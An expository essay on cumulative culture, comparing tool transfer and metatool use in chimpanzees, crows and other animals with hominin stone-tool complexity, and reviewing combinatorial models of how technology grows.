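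Hernandez-Aguilar and colleagues looked for the same thing at Dindefelo, in Senegal, in almost 15 hours of video from automatic cameras. They recorded 33 tool transfers, of which 19 involved dipping for ants, 10 fishing for algae and 4 fishing for termites. Few of them looked like deliberate help:

| What happened | Transfers |
|---|---|
| One chimpanzee left a tool and another took it | 14 |
| One let another take its tool | 13 |
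| One picked up a piece that had broken off another's tool | 3 |
| One took a tool while its owner resisted | 2 |
| One offered its tool to another | 1 |

In the only offer, a mother called Soukki left her stick in an ant nest and fetched her daughter Saïsaï, who was wandering off. Saïsaï pulled out the stick and ate the ants while Soukki watched.

The researchers compared what both chimpanzees did in the 30 seconds before and after each transfer, leaving out abandoned tools. On average, the share of time spent using tools rose by about 56 percentage points for recipients and fell by about 32 for the previous owners. Recipients also put a tool into the nest, mound or water more often, and in some analyses they ate more often. The previous owners didn't eat significantly less. Hernandez-Aguilar and colleagues conclude that the transfers are a form of teaching.

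The evidence for this is weak. Each statistical model used only 4 to 11 transfers, because the chimpanzees often moved out of view. More importantly, an animal that has just acquired a tool will almost certainly use it more over the next half minute, whether or not it learns anything. Ten of the 33 recipients were adults, and four of the transfers were from offspring to their mothers, so these are hard to describe as teaching. To show that transfers help young chimpanzees learn, researchers would have to find out whether those that receive more tools become skilled earlier.

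Chimpanzee mothers at Goualougo, where termite fishing is more complicated than at Gombe, often take an active part in transferring tools to their young. Mothers at Gombe more often just let their young take the tool. If this pattern holds at more sites, chimpanzees give more help where there is more to learn. That would help to preserve a complicated technique, but it wouldn't by itself improve the technique.

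### Is human culture open-ended?

By 2024 it was less clear that cumulative culture separated humans from other animals. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) propose open-endedness as the dividing line instead. They argue that animal cultures can accumulate changes but eventually stop, while human culture has no such fixed limit.

They reached this view by comparing human culture with animal cultures and with other forms of inheritance. These included epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit changes in how their genes work without any change to the DNA sequence, and parental effects, in which parents influence their offspring in other ways. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* gives the example of leafcutter ants. A new queen takes a mouthful of fungus from her mother's nest to start her own.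 Ants have done this for millions of years, and their fungus is now genetically different from its wild relatives.

Because accurate transmission and accumulation are not unique to humans, Morgan and Feldman doubt that either can explain human success. They considered seven other explanations, including the routes by which culture passes between individuals and people's ability to make changes deliberately rather than at random. They settled on the range of possible variation, which seems to be unlimited only in human culture.

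Morgan suggests that the reason lies in how people plan. Morgan's example is making breakfast, in which getting out the pots, measuring the ingredients and cooking them are subgoals with steps of their own. If other animals find it hard to keep track of goals within goals, they can't retain a technique once it gets too elaborate, however faithfully they copy each other.

Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022) had already proposed, in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, that human culture changed from a bounded system into an unbounded one. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* distinguishes between getting better at exploiting the same natural phenomena and exploiting new ones. Making a spear straighter exploits the same phenomena better, while a bow also exploits the springiness of wood. Mesoudi and Thornton suspected that their extended criteria,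 not the core ones, explain human success.

It is hard to prove that a culture is open-ended, because nobody can observe it for ever. A long period without progress doesn't prove that it has reached its limit either. Jelbert and colleagues date the first clear signs of human cumulative culture to at least 100,000 years ago, and possible signs to 1.6 million years ago. Someone who had watched early toolmakers for 4,300 years, the known age of chimpanzee nut cracking, might well have concluded that they had reached their limit.

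Experiments could still test parts of the claim. Up to 2018, every experiment on cumulative culture in animals had allowed improvement in only one behaviour and only up to one best solution, so none could have revealed an open-ended animal culture even if it existed. Experiments on people have been less restricted. In one that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, players in a computer task combined simple resources into tools such as axes, and could then use an axe to crush berries for paint.

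New Caledonian crows can push tubes together to make a longer tool, so researchers could try something similar with them. Each bird in a chain would start with what the last one had built, using parts that fit together in many ways, with different foods within reach of different combinations. If the birds in every chain stopped improving their tools at about the same point, while better combinations were still available, that would suggest a ceiling. If they kept finding new combinations and new uses for them, that would be a serious problem for Morgan and Feldman's argument.

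Morgan's subgoal explanation needs a separate test. Researchers could lock the chimpanzees' wooden balls inside a second box, then lock whatever opens that box inside a third, and train a demonstrator on each version. They would also need a version with just as many steps but no goals within goals. If Morgan is right, chimpanzees should reach their limit much sooner with the nested boxes.

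## Which species use tools to make other tools?

People seldom make anything complicated with their bare hands. They use tools, and somebody usually made those tools with other tools. Some animals also use one tool on another, but researchers often lump together four kinds of behaviour that demand very different things of the animal:

| Behaviour | Example | Which species do it |
|---|---|---|
| Using several tools in order | Opening a tunnel with a stick, then fishing for termites with a stem | Chimpanzees, Goffin's cockatoos and humans, among others |
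| Using a tool to fetch a tool (a metatool) | Pulling a long stick out of a box with a short one | Several apes, monkeys and crows, mostly in captivity; humans |
| Using a tool to shape a tool (a toolmaking tool) | Knocking a sharp flake off a stone with another stone, then cutting with it | A few captive apes that people taught; humans |
| Using made tools to make tools that make tools | Trimming a piece of antler with a flake, then shaping a spear point with the antler | Only humans, as far as anyone knows |

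When a chimpanzee wedges a stone under its anvil, the stone steadies the anvil but doesn't fetch or shape it, so this isn't clearly a case of using one tool to get or make another. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, class the wedge as a possible composite tool and know of no other candidate in wild animals.

Some researchers use the word "metatool" both for using one tool to fetch another and for using one tool to shape another, which makes it easy to read too much into the best-known experiments on crows. *Spontaneous Metatool Use by New Caledonian Crows* (Taylor, Hunt and colleagues, 2007) introduces its experiments by explaining how important it was that early humans used simple stone tools to make better ones. But the crows only used one tool to fetch another, without changing it.

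### Crows that fetch one tool with another

Wild animals occasionally use one tool to get another. Chimpanzees at Bossou use sticks to retrieve their leaf sponges from tree holes. In Brazil's Serra da Capivara, Massimo Mannu and Eduardo Ottoni three times saw capuchins loosen a pebble from rock with a smaller stone and then use the pebble as a tool. But most of the evidence comes from experiments.

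Taylor and colleagues tested seven wild-caught New Caledonian crows. They put meat at the bottom of a hole 15 cm deep. An 18 cm stick, long enough to reach the meat, lay behind the bars of a box 1.75 metres away, where a crow couldn't get it with its beak. A second box held a stone. In front of the boxes was a 5 cm stick, too short to reach the meat but long enough to pull out the longer one.

Three of the seven crows made no mistakes on the first trial, and a fourth also got the meat after briefly trying the short stick in the hole. The other three first succeeded on their 5th, 19th and 23rd trials. All seven probed the box containing the stick before the box containing the stone. In earlier experiments with a similar design, five of six gorillas and three of five orangutans used one tool on another on their first trial.

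Taylor and colleagues suggest that the crows reasoned by analogy: a stick can get food that is out of reach, so it can also get another stick. However, the crows had already practised nearly every part of the task. In ten trials, each had pulled the long stick out of the box by an end that poked out between the bars, then used it to get meat. In another ten, each had found that the short stick couldn't reach the meat.

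Pigeons can combine steps they have learned separately. Robert Epstein and colleagues trained some to push a box towards a green spot and, in other sessions, to climb on a fixed box and peck at a picture of a banana. When the box was in the wrong place and there was no spot, the pigeons pushed it under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Pigeons that had learned only one of the steps never managed it. Wimpenny and colleagues point out that Taylor's crows could have done something similar. The crows may also have ignored the stone because they don't normally get food with stones.

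In a second experiment, Taylor and colleagues left the long stick in the open and put the short one in the box. All six crows still first poked the long stick into the box, though usually only briefly. The researchers see the quick correction as a sign of understanding, but the mistake itself looks more like habit.

Wimpenny and colleagues lengthened the task, so that a crow might have to use a 6 cm stick to get a 10 cm one out of a tube, use that to get a 20 cm one, and use the longest to reach the food. Three crows that had practised pulling tools out of tubes with their beaks used one tool to fetch another on their first trials. Three that hadn't practised did so in only 4 of their first 20 trials, and never reached the food. Over the whole study, four of seven crows repeatedly solved the three-tool version. Practice helped but wasn't essential, and the researchers found no firm evidence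 of human-like planning. Apes have since used up to five tools in a row, according to *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes*.

The best evidence for planning comes from *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues, 2019), in which a wooden screen hid each stage from the others. In one version, a crow had to carry a short stick to a tube, use it to pull out a stone, and drop the stone onto a platform that collapsed and released meat. A second stick, in another compartment, was no use. The crow could see only one stage at a time, so it had to remember where the stone was and what it was for.

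Eleven crows started with this version. Eight eventually got 16 out of 20 trials right, four of them with few errors. When they then had to use a stone to get a stick, only four of the eleven succeeded. In the last experiment, both places held the same kind of tool, but the crow could get only one out with what it was carrying. The three crows tested got 18, 17 and 16 out of 20 right in the stick version straight away. None passed the stone version in its first 20 trials.

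The screen rules out the possibility that the crows were simply reacting to whatever was in front of them. But the birds needed a lot of training and made about 31 errors on average in the second stage alone, so some of them may have learned rules instead of planning. The last experiment is the most convincing because the birds had little time to learn, but it involved only three of them and only half of it worked.

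A crow that plans several moves ahead still isn't making a tool with a tool. It has little reason to, because its beak cuts and trims twigs well, as a chimpanzee's teeth and hands do. But neither animal can shape materials that its body can't cut. That rules out stone, and with it the sharp edges the animal would need to work hard wood or bone.

### Apes and monkeys that break stones

The best-known stone flaker among apes is Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among people and learned to communicate with symbols. In the early 1990s the archaeologist Nicholas Toth taught Kanzi to knock a flake off a stone and use it to cut a cord that held a box of food shut. Kanzi had trouble hitting the stone hard enough, so he began throwing stones at the hard floor instead, a method nobody had shown him. Toth and his colleagues judged him a less skilled flaker than the earliest known Oldowan toolmakers.

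Kanzi the bonobo used a tool to make another tool when he struck one stone with another. He also made tools by throwing a stone at the floor, but that doesn't count as using a tool to make a tool, because the floor isn't a tool, just as the anvil on which a thrush breaks snails isn't.

Apes without Kanzi's upbringing have done much worse. Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues (2021) tested 11 chimpanzees that were new to the task, and none made or used a stone flake (*Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*). *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* reports that chimpanzees didn't learn the skill from others either.

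Orangutans came closer in *Experimental investigation of orangutans' lithic percussive and sharp stone tool behaviours*. The researchers gave two untrained orangutans a hammer, a stone to break and a box of food they had to cut open. Both used the hammer to hit things, but neither made a sharp stone. Given a human-made flake, the younger orangutan, a seven-year-old, used it to pierce the box's silicone seal. The researchers then tried to make sharp stones seem valuable by trading for them. The stone accidentally came loose from its mounting, and the same orangutan bashed it on the concrete floor, breaking off three sharp pieces.

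An orangutan can recognise a useful edge without training, and can break a stone. It's less clear whether this one broke the stone to get an edge, since orangutans may bash things for other reasons.

Wild monkeys make stone flakes, apparently without intending to. The capuchins of Serra da Capivara knock them off while pounding quartz, and long-tailed macaques in Thailand do so when they try to crack oil-palm nuts and hit the stone instead. Chimpanzees that crack nuts also sometimes miss and break off small pieces. No one has reported any of these animals using the broken pieces to cut. Chimpanzees may not need to, because their teeth are sharp enough for most of what they eat.

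Any animal that pounds things with stones for long enough will probably break off sharp flakes by accident. Early humans may well have got their first flakes this way, while trying to open nuts or bones. If so, the important change was finding a use for the sharp edge, perhaps cutting meat from carcasses, rather than learning to break stones.

### From the first flakes to glue

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, though some archaeologists have disputed whether the tools belong to the layer that gave that date. The makers rested a stone on an anvil and hit it with another stone. They were hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.

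By about 2.6 million years ago, and possibly earlier, hominins were regularly making Oldowan tools, named after Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. The toolmaker held the core, the stone to be flaked, in one hand and struck it near the edge with a hammerstone, turning the core to find new places to strike.

*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates from the dates of known sites that the Oldowan began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago, and that deliberate flaking of any kind began about 3.9 million years ago. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the dates of African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the skill.

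The absence of long gaps could mean that hominins passed flaking on without a break for hundreds of thousands of years, but there would also be no long gaps if flaking was easy enough to reinvent. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* argues that hominins didn't have to learn it from each other, and *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* applies to early stone tools the idea that apes' techniques are latent solutions. By contrast, Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, cites an experiment in which modern beginners struggled to make even simple flakes with nobody to learn from, and did better when someone taught them with gestures and words. The experiment shows that teaching is useful, but not that it was necessary.

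A toolmaker can also use a flake to make other tools. Wear on some flakes from Koobi Fora, in Kenya, suggests that hominins used them on wood about 1.5 million years ago. If they were sharpening sticks, they used a hammerstone to make a flake and the flake to make a third tool. The earliest wooden spears that survive well enough to show how people shaped them, from Schöningen in Germany, are only roughly 200,000 to 300,000 years old.

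Later toolmakers removed a series of small flakes to shape a core, then struck off a larger flake whose form they had largely determined in advance. Archaeologists call a core shaped this way a prepared core. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* describes handaxes from Jaljulia, in Israel, that people had reused as prepared cores, and cites an argument that such pieces are evidence of cumulative culture. Some may not be evidence of it, because much simpler flaking can also produce some cores that look prepared.

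Hafting, fixing a stone to a handle or shaft, is harder to explain away. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates its beginnings to the Middle Pleistocene, between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, and argues that it would be extremely difficult to learn just by watching. Unlike the crows that joined ready-made syringe parts, the toolmaker has to shape two different materials to fit together, and often needs glue as well. Neanderthals made glue by heating birch bark until it gave off tar.

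People could then use hafted tools to shape larger things. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) mentions Middle Pleistocene structures built from logs cut with hafted tools. Industrial machine tools, which cut the parts for other machines, are a very distant extension of the same practice.

### A termite stick and a bow and arrow

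The archaeologist Miriam Haidle devised diagrams, called cognigrams, that chart the steps between having a need, such as hunger, and satisfying it. They show each object the animal or person has to attend to, each smaller problem that comes up, and each response to those problems. An animal that picks up a fallen fruit and eats it takes almost no intermediate steps, but it takes more if it first has to find and prepare a tool.

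A chimpanzee has two sub-goals before it can fish at an above-ground termite mound. It needs a flexible probe, which it makes by picking and trimming a stem, and an open hole, which it can make with a finger.

Now take a hunter who wants to make a plain wooden bow and one stone-tipped arrow without feathers. Even this simple design has at least nine sub-goals:

1. Strike flakes from a stone, for cutting and scraping.
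2. Cut a length of wood and scrape it into a bow.
3. Twist animal sinew into a string.
4. Cut and straighten a shaft for the arrow.
5. Shape a stone tip.
6. Light a fire.
7. Melt resin to make glue.
8. Fix the tip to the shaft with glue and more sinew.
9. String the bow.

The finished bow and arrow contain five materials: wood for the bow, wood for the shaft, sinew, stone and resin. Making them takes at least four other tools (a hammerstone, a cutting flake, a scraper and a stick for spreading hot glue), not counting the fire and whatever the hunter used to light it.

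| | Termite stick | Stick and probe for an underground nest | Bow and arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools used to get the food | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tools used to make those tools | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Materials in the finished tools | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Sub-goals before getting any food | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Longest chain of tools, each used to make the next | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The four sub-goals for the underground nest are a stout stick, a tunnel, a stem and a frayed tip. The totals would change with a different design or a finer division of the work. For example, a hunter who bound the tip on with sinew alone would not need the fire, the glue or the stick for spreading it. But by any reasonable count, making the termite stick would still involve no toolmaking tool.

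The longest chain for the bow, from hammerstone to flake to bow, has three tools, the same as for a sharpened stick. The bow takes much more work mainly because its maker has to combine the results of several separate lines of work. Haidle and Marlize Lombard, who drew cognigrams for a bow and arrow in 2012, similarly concluded that neither a bow nor a stone-tipped arrow is by itself more demanding than earlier hafted tools, and that the novelty was a pair of tools that each depend on the other.

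Different people can do the separate jobs involved in making a bow and arrows, and on different days. Someone can keep a supply of sinew and resin for an arrow that nobody needs yet, whereas a chimpanzee rarely prepares anything so far ahead of its meal. But a long series of steps isn't always evidence of much thinking at the time. A hunter who has made dozens of bows may be following a familiar routine, much as a well-trained crow might.

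Heflin (2011) argues in *A Unifying Account of Technological Knowledge* that the individual things animals and humans make often differ in degree, not in kind. This seems right for single tools, since a crow's hook is more carefully made than many Oldowan flakes. It's harder to say the same of toolmaking chains, in which one tool is used to make the next, because no one has seen a wild animal use one tool to make another.

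### Counting steps in stone tools

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps, or "procedural units", used to make stone tools at sites from across the archaeological record. In an earlier thesis, Paige applied the same approach to 56 toolmaking sequences and listed 33 procedural units, including striking with a hard hammer, turning the core, heating the stone and grinding an edge.

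Judging which tools were unusually complicated requires an estimate of how many steps a toolmaker could manage without cumulative culture. That estimate drew on ape tools, flaking by modern beginners, and an experiment in which Mark Moore and Yinika Perston flaked stones competently but chose where to strike at random, with no design in mind. Paige's thesis counts up to five steps in the experiment's flaking sequences, and some of the resulting cores looked prepared. Chimpanzee nut cracking scored two, for the hammer and the anvil, and the brush-tipped termite probe from Goualougo scored six.

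Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* and Arizona State University give these ranges for the published study:

| Tools | Number of steps |
|---|---|
| Ape tools, beginners' flaking and random flaking | 1–6 |
| Stone tools from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| Stone tools from 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| Stone tools from the last 600,000 years | 5–18 |

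Scientific American puts the longest sequence at 19 steps, for blades that people made in Finland about 10,000 years ago. The makers used pressure and several kinds of hammering, and probably fixed the core in a holder. Neanderthal tools took between 9 and 13 steps, so Neanderthals also went well beyond the apes.

Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins were relying on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. The thesis had dated this shift to about 1.8 million years ago, because a few tools from a site in Uganda took seven steps to make, one more than the chimpanzee probe. The later date marks when tools became clearly more complicated than the baselines, which seems the better test because a single extra step could easily result from how someone counted.

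Paige's method also counted every technique reported at a site as part of one sequence, even if the toolmakers used some of them on different tools. At sites with many kinds of tool, that would make the sequence longer than the one used to make any single tool. The sample also has many more recent sites than old ones, so the longest sequence is more likely to be a recent one. But the median sequence in the thesis also doubled, from 5 steps to 10, after about 770,000 years ago, and a larger sample alone wouldn't cause that.

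More steps in making a tool don't necessarily mean a deeper chain of tools used to make other tools. A chimpanzee makes a termite probe in six steps with its teeth and hands, while the Lomekwi toolmakers took two steps but used one stone to break another. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* measures something closer to depth, the number of levels of action nested within one another. Oldowan flaking has four levels. The later Acheulean method has six because the toolmaker first prepares the place to strike, which takes steps of its own.

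Both measures use only stone, because little else survives from so long ago. Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that wooden structures, ropes or nets could have been part of cumulative culture more than 600,000 years ago without leaving a trace. *Searching for the earliest archaeological record* makes a similar point about apes and monkeys, which make most of their tools from wood, leaves and grass.

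The comparison with apes is rather unfair to early hominins, because the highest ape score comes from a plant tool that would rot within weeks, while hominins are scored only on their stone tools. If a hominin two million years ago had used a flake to make something as elaborate as a brush-tipped probe, archaeologists would almost certainly have found only the flake. The 600,000-year date is therefore better evidence that cumulative culture existed by then than that it was absent before.

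## How does technology grow when inventions are built from earlier inventions?

Someone who makes a bow and arrow combines things that people already knew how to make, such as string, glue and stone points. In *Does Technology Evolve?*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2009) argues that technology as a whole grows in much the same way. People combine existing technologies into new ones, some of which become parts of later inventions. Occasionally, people also find a use for a newly discovered natural phenomenon, which gives them another kind of part to build with.

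*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) uses radio as an example. In 1912, engineers combined the triode, a type of vacuum tube, with other circuit parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier let engineers build an oscillator, which generates a pure wave, and the two helped them build a mixer, which shifts a signal's frequency. Radio transmitters and receivers followed, and then broadcasting.

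In New Scientist (2009), Arthur compares technology to a coral reef, which creates itself from itself with the help of small organisms. People do the inventing, but what they can invent depends on the inventions they inherit.

That doesn't explain why technology would speed up as it grows, or why chimpanzee and crow technology hasn't. Several researchers have modeled what happens when inventions can become parts of other inventions.

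### Evolving a calculator from one simple part

Arthur and Wolfgang Polak simulated the evolution of logic circuits, which take in 1s and 0s and put out 1s and 0s according to a fixed rule. Most runs began with a single part, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only if both inputs are 1. They also listed useful jobs for the circuits to do, from reversing a single digit to adding two eight-digit binary numbers.

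At each step, the program wired together between 2 and 12 parts at random and compared the result with the list of jobs. It kept the new circuit if it came closer to doing one of the jobs than any earlier circuit had, or if it did the same thing more efficiently. The program could then use that circuit as a part in later ones.

The most impressive result was a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. It has 16 inputs and 9 outputs. More than 10^177,554 functions are possible with that many inputs and outputs, and only one of them is correct addition, so a random search would have practically no chance of finding it. With a list of jobs chosen to be useful for addition, the program found the circuit within 64,000 steps. With a broader list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find a circuit that adds even four-digit binary numbers.

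Simpler circuits had to come first. One of the jobs on the list was the "full adder", which adds two digits and a third carried over from the previous column. When Arthur and Polak took it off the list, the program couldn't find a circuit for adding two-digit numbers in a million steps. Replacing the intermediate jobs with arbitrary ones of the same size also gave worse results, so the easier jobs had to produce parts that were useful for the harder ones.

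A circuit could be useful before it fully worked. A circuit the program labelled TECH-712 got two of the sum's three digits right when adding two-digit numbers. The program later built a correct adder by attaching parts that fixed the third digit.

In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur describes long periods in which little happened, followed by bursts of progress. A full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, and circuits for adding two-, three- and four-digit numbers would follow fairly quickly. Different runs produced the same simple circuits in a different order, so they often built the complicated ones from different parts.

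The main weakness of the simulation is that people wrote the list of jobs, chose ones that build on each other, and had the program give credit for partial solutions. Arthur and Polak acknowledge that no such list exists in the real world and that inventors don't usually combine things at random. A chimpanzee that happened to fix a stone to a stick would have little reason to keep the result unless it already had a use for it. The simulation is good evidence that complicated inventions need useful intermediate ones, but it can't show how often an animal's surroundings provide uses for those intermediates.

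### An illustration with five techniques

A hypothetical example shows how much the growth of technology depends on reusing earlier inventions. Suppose a group knows five techniques and tries each pair once, with a chance *p* that a pair produces a useful new technique.

Five techniques make ten pairs. If *p* is 0.10, the group can expect one pair to produce a new technique. If the group can't combine that technique with anything, it has nothing left to try, and the total stops at 6.

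Now suppose the group can reuse what it invents. *M* techniques make *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs, so the total after each round of trying is:

*M*(next) = 5 + *p* × *M*(*M* − 1)/2

The 5 is the number of original techniques, and the rest is the expected number of successes from all the pairs tried so far, with each pair tried only once.

| Starting techniques | Chance of success, *p* | Can the group reuse its inventions? | Result |
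|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | No | Stops at 6 |
| 5 | 0.10 | Yes | Stalls near 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.12 | Yes | Grows without limit |
| 6 | 0.10 | Yes | Grows without limit |

A technique added to a stock of *M* makes *M* new pairs, so on average it leads to *pM* further techniques. When *p* is 0.10 and there are 7.3 techniques, each addition leads to only about 0.73 more, and growth dies away. With more than ten techniques at the same *p*, each addition would lead to more than one, and growth would sustain itself. A group that starts with *N* techniques reaches self-sustaining growth if 2*pN* is greater than (1 + *p*/2)². A group starting with five techniques therefore needs *p* to be above about 0.111, and a group starting with six needs it to be above about 0.091.

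Even a group whose technology will grow without limit can seem to make little progress at first. If it starts with five techniques and *p* is 0.12, it has about 10 after ten rounds, 50 after 20, 1,330 after 22 and 106,000 after 23. After ten rounds, this group has about ten techniques and the other about seven, so someone who stopped watching then might not guess how differently they would turn out.

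In this example, reuse is necessary for unlimited growth but not sufficient. A small difference in the chance of success, *p*, or one extra technique at the start can determine whether growth is unlimited. A higher *p* could come from greater intelligence, but also from better hands or easier materials, and a group might start with more techniques because its members learn well from each other. A vast difference in technology therefore doesn't require a vast difference in ability, though it could still come from one, because we can't tell from the arithmetic how close any real species is to the threshold.

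The formula also leaves out luck because it works with averages. A real group can't have 7.3 techniques, and with *p* at 0.10 it has about a 35% chance of getting nothing from its first ten pairs and being stuck with the five techniques it started with. Even at 0.12, the chance is 28%.

### The theory of the adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the new things that could arise next, given what already exists. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a formula for how the number of things grows as people, or some other process, explore these possibilities:

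*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ C(*M*ₜ, *i*), adding up the terms from *i* = 2 to *i* = *M*ₜ

- ***M*ₜ** is the number of different objects at step *t*. They could be tools, goods or ideas.
- **μ** is the share of objects that disappear at each step.
- ***i*** is the number of objects in a combination.
- **C(*M*ₜ, *i*)** is the number of ways to choose *i* objects from *M*ₜ. Five objects, for example, make ten pairs and ten groups of three.
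- **αᵢ** is the share of combinations of size *i* that produce a new object in one step. It usually gets smaller as *i* gets larger, because it's harder to make many things work together.

*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) presents an earlier version of the model, in which people can also produce a new good by modifying a single old one, as they did with axes. Its example of a successful pairing is the aeroplane, which combined the glider with the internal combustion engine.

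The equation typically produces a long flat stretch and then a sudden rise. In the simplest version, αᵢ is the same for combinations of every size. Ten objects make 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, and eleven make 2,036. Each new object at least doubles the number of possible combinations and so at least halves the wait for the next object. If α is tiny, the first few waits are very long, but later ones shrink to almost nothing.

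Cortês and colleagues ran this version until there were more than ten billion objects. With α at 0.0001 and no losses, this took 7,800 steps starting from two objects and 20 starting from ten. Making larger combinations harder lengthened the initial period of slow growth but did not prevent the rise. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives that, in continuous time, the number of objects becomes infinite at a finite time. It also mentions a model in which ageing effects sometimes prevent this.

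Losing objects can stop the growth, but only if the loss rate is above a threshold. With two starting objects and α at 0.01, that threshold is 0.5% per step. At 1%, all the objects eventually disappear, while at 0.4% the number still explodes, but after 167 steps instead of the 85 it takes without losses. The number can hold steady only if the loss rate is almost exactly at the threshold.

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, added chance to the model and proved that it must end in either explosion or extinction. In ten runs, each starting with ten objects and using a 1% loss rate, seven exploded and three died out. Once a run had about 100 objects, it exploded very quickly, but before then it could either explode or die out.

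The group with five techniques in the illustration could stall without losing anything. That can't happen in the equation, because every combination gets a new chance at every step, even if it has already failed. Cortês and colleagues point out that the equation also counts the same successes repeatedly, and they correct for this in a version where every combination works. The correction makes little difference in that version because the explosion comes almost immediately anyway. When few combinations work, the correction can determine whether there is an explosion at all.

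Neither assumption is quite right. A failed combination may be worth trying again if the maker was clumsy or had poor glue, but not if the combination itself is useless.

### Losing techniques that others depend on

In 2011, Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Kimmo Eriksson modelled culture as a collection of traits that appear and disappear at random, with rates that depend on the traits already present. They compared traits that arise independently with traits that arise from earlier ones.

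If techniques don't build on one another, invention and loss eventually balance. Suppose a group invents two techniques per generation and forgets a tenth of those it has. It will settle at about 20 techniques, because at that point it forgets two for every two it invents. If new techniques come from old ones, a larger stock can produce more of them, and invention may outpace loss.

*Cultural traits operating in senders are driving forces of cultural evolution* lists three ways new traits can come from existing ones: people can modify a trait, split it into several, or combine it with others. Mesoudi and Thornton give an example of this dependence, taken from Enquist and colleagues, in which each partial solution to the four-colour conjecture in mathematics built on the last. Traits can also interfere with each other, as *Epistasis between cultural traits causes paradigm shifts in cultural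 evolution* mentions.

Dependence makes losses more serious, too. A group that forgets how to make string will soon have no working bows. The adjacent-possible equation leaves this out. It removes each object independently, so a simulated group could lose string and go on making bows. In a more realistic version, small cultures would probably be more fragile, unless people had several ways of making the things they depended on most.

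### Too many ideas to test

Weitzman (1998) argues in *Recombinant Growth* that people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth more than any shortage of ideas does. For example, Thomas Edison could easily think of materials to try as a light bulb filament, but trying thousands of them took a great deal of work.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, a review of such models, gives an example with 100 ideas, where 1% of pairs turn out to be useful. The 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 pairs that nobody has tried, and these yield another 61. (With 50 starting ideas instead of 100, the same arithmetic would stall at about 90.)

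Now suppose each test costs a million dollars. If the United States had spent its entire 2020 output on testing, it could have tested 21 million pairs that year. That would be enough for the first few rounds, but by the sixth round there are 153 million new pairs. From then on, progress depends on how much a society can spend on testing, and in Weitzman's model, progress settles into steady exponential growth.

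The limit on testing time matters most to a society that already has a lot of technology. Forty techniques make only 780 pairs, which a group could probably test in a few generations if it were inclined to. Lack of time is therefore unlikely to be the main reason a species with a few dozen techniques doesn't take off.

Good ideas may also become harder to find. The same review describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which the usefulness of combinations follows a bell curve. When the best technique so far is average, half of new combinations beat it. When it is five standard deviations above average, fewer than one in three million do. In Jones's model, the number of combinations grows fast enough to offset this, again producing steady exponential growth. But this result assumes that inventors can pick out the promising combinations at no cost. If they had to pay to test each one,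 progress would slow.

People also have to learn what earlier generations worked out before they can improve a technique, and this learning takes effort. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, modelled a culture in which learning takes more effort as the culture becomes more complex. That culture eventually reached a limit beyond which no further innovation was possible, so building on earlier inventions doesn't guarantee that a culture can keep advancing. Mesoudi also explored innovations that make learning easier, of which writing would be a real example.

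### How well do the models fit the data?

Koppl and colleagues fitted their 2018 model to estimates of world economic output from AD 1 to 2015. They assumed output depends on the variety of goods, the amount of capital and the number of people. The model started with 50 or 88 kinds of goods and a very low chance that any combination would succeed. It produced output that stayed flat for a long time and then rose steeply in the modern era. They concluded that the Industrial Revolution was the "inevitable consequence of the human propensities to tinker, talk and trade".

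The fit is weak evidence for this. Koppl and colleagues chose the model's settings to match the history they wanted to explain. They also used historical population estimates as an input instead of having the model predict population. World population stayed nearly flat and then rose steeply, much as world output did, so some of the resemblance comes from that input. Steel and colleagues say only that their model fits the history of tools "at least qualitatively", and they accept that outside causes could produce a similar curve by raising the rate of invention.

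The shape of the curve would be more informative if the models could easily have produced a different one. In the basic equation, several assumptions all but guarantee an explosion once losses are low enough:

- The chance that a combination of a given size will succeed doesn't fall as the number of objects grows.
- Any object can combine with any other.
- People can try every combination, however many there are.
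- Combinations that have failed get another chance at each step.

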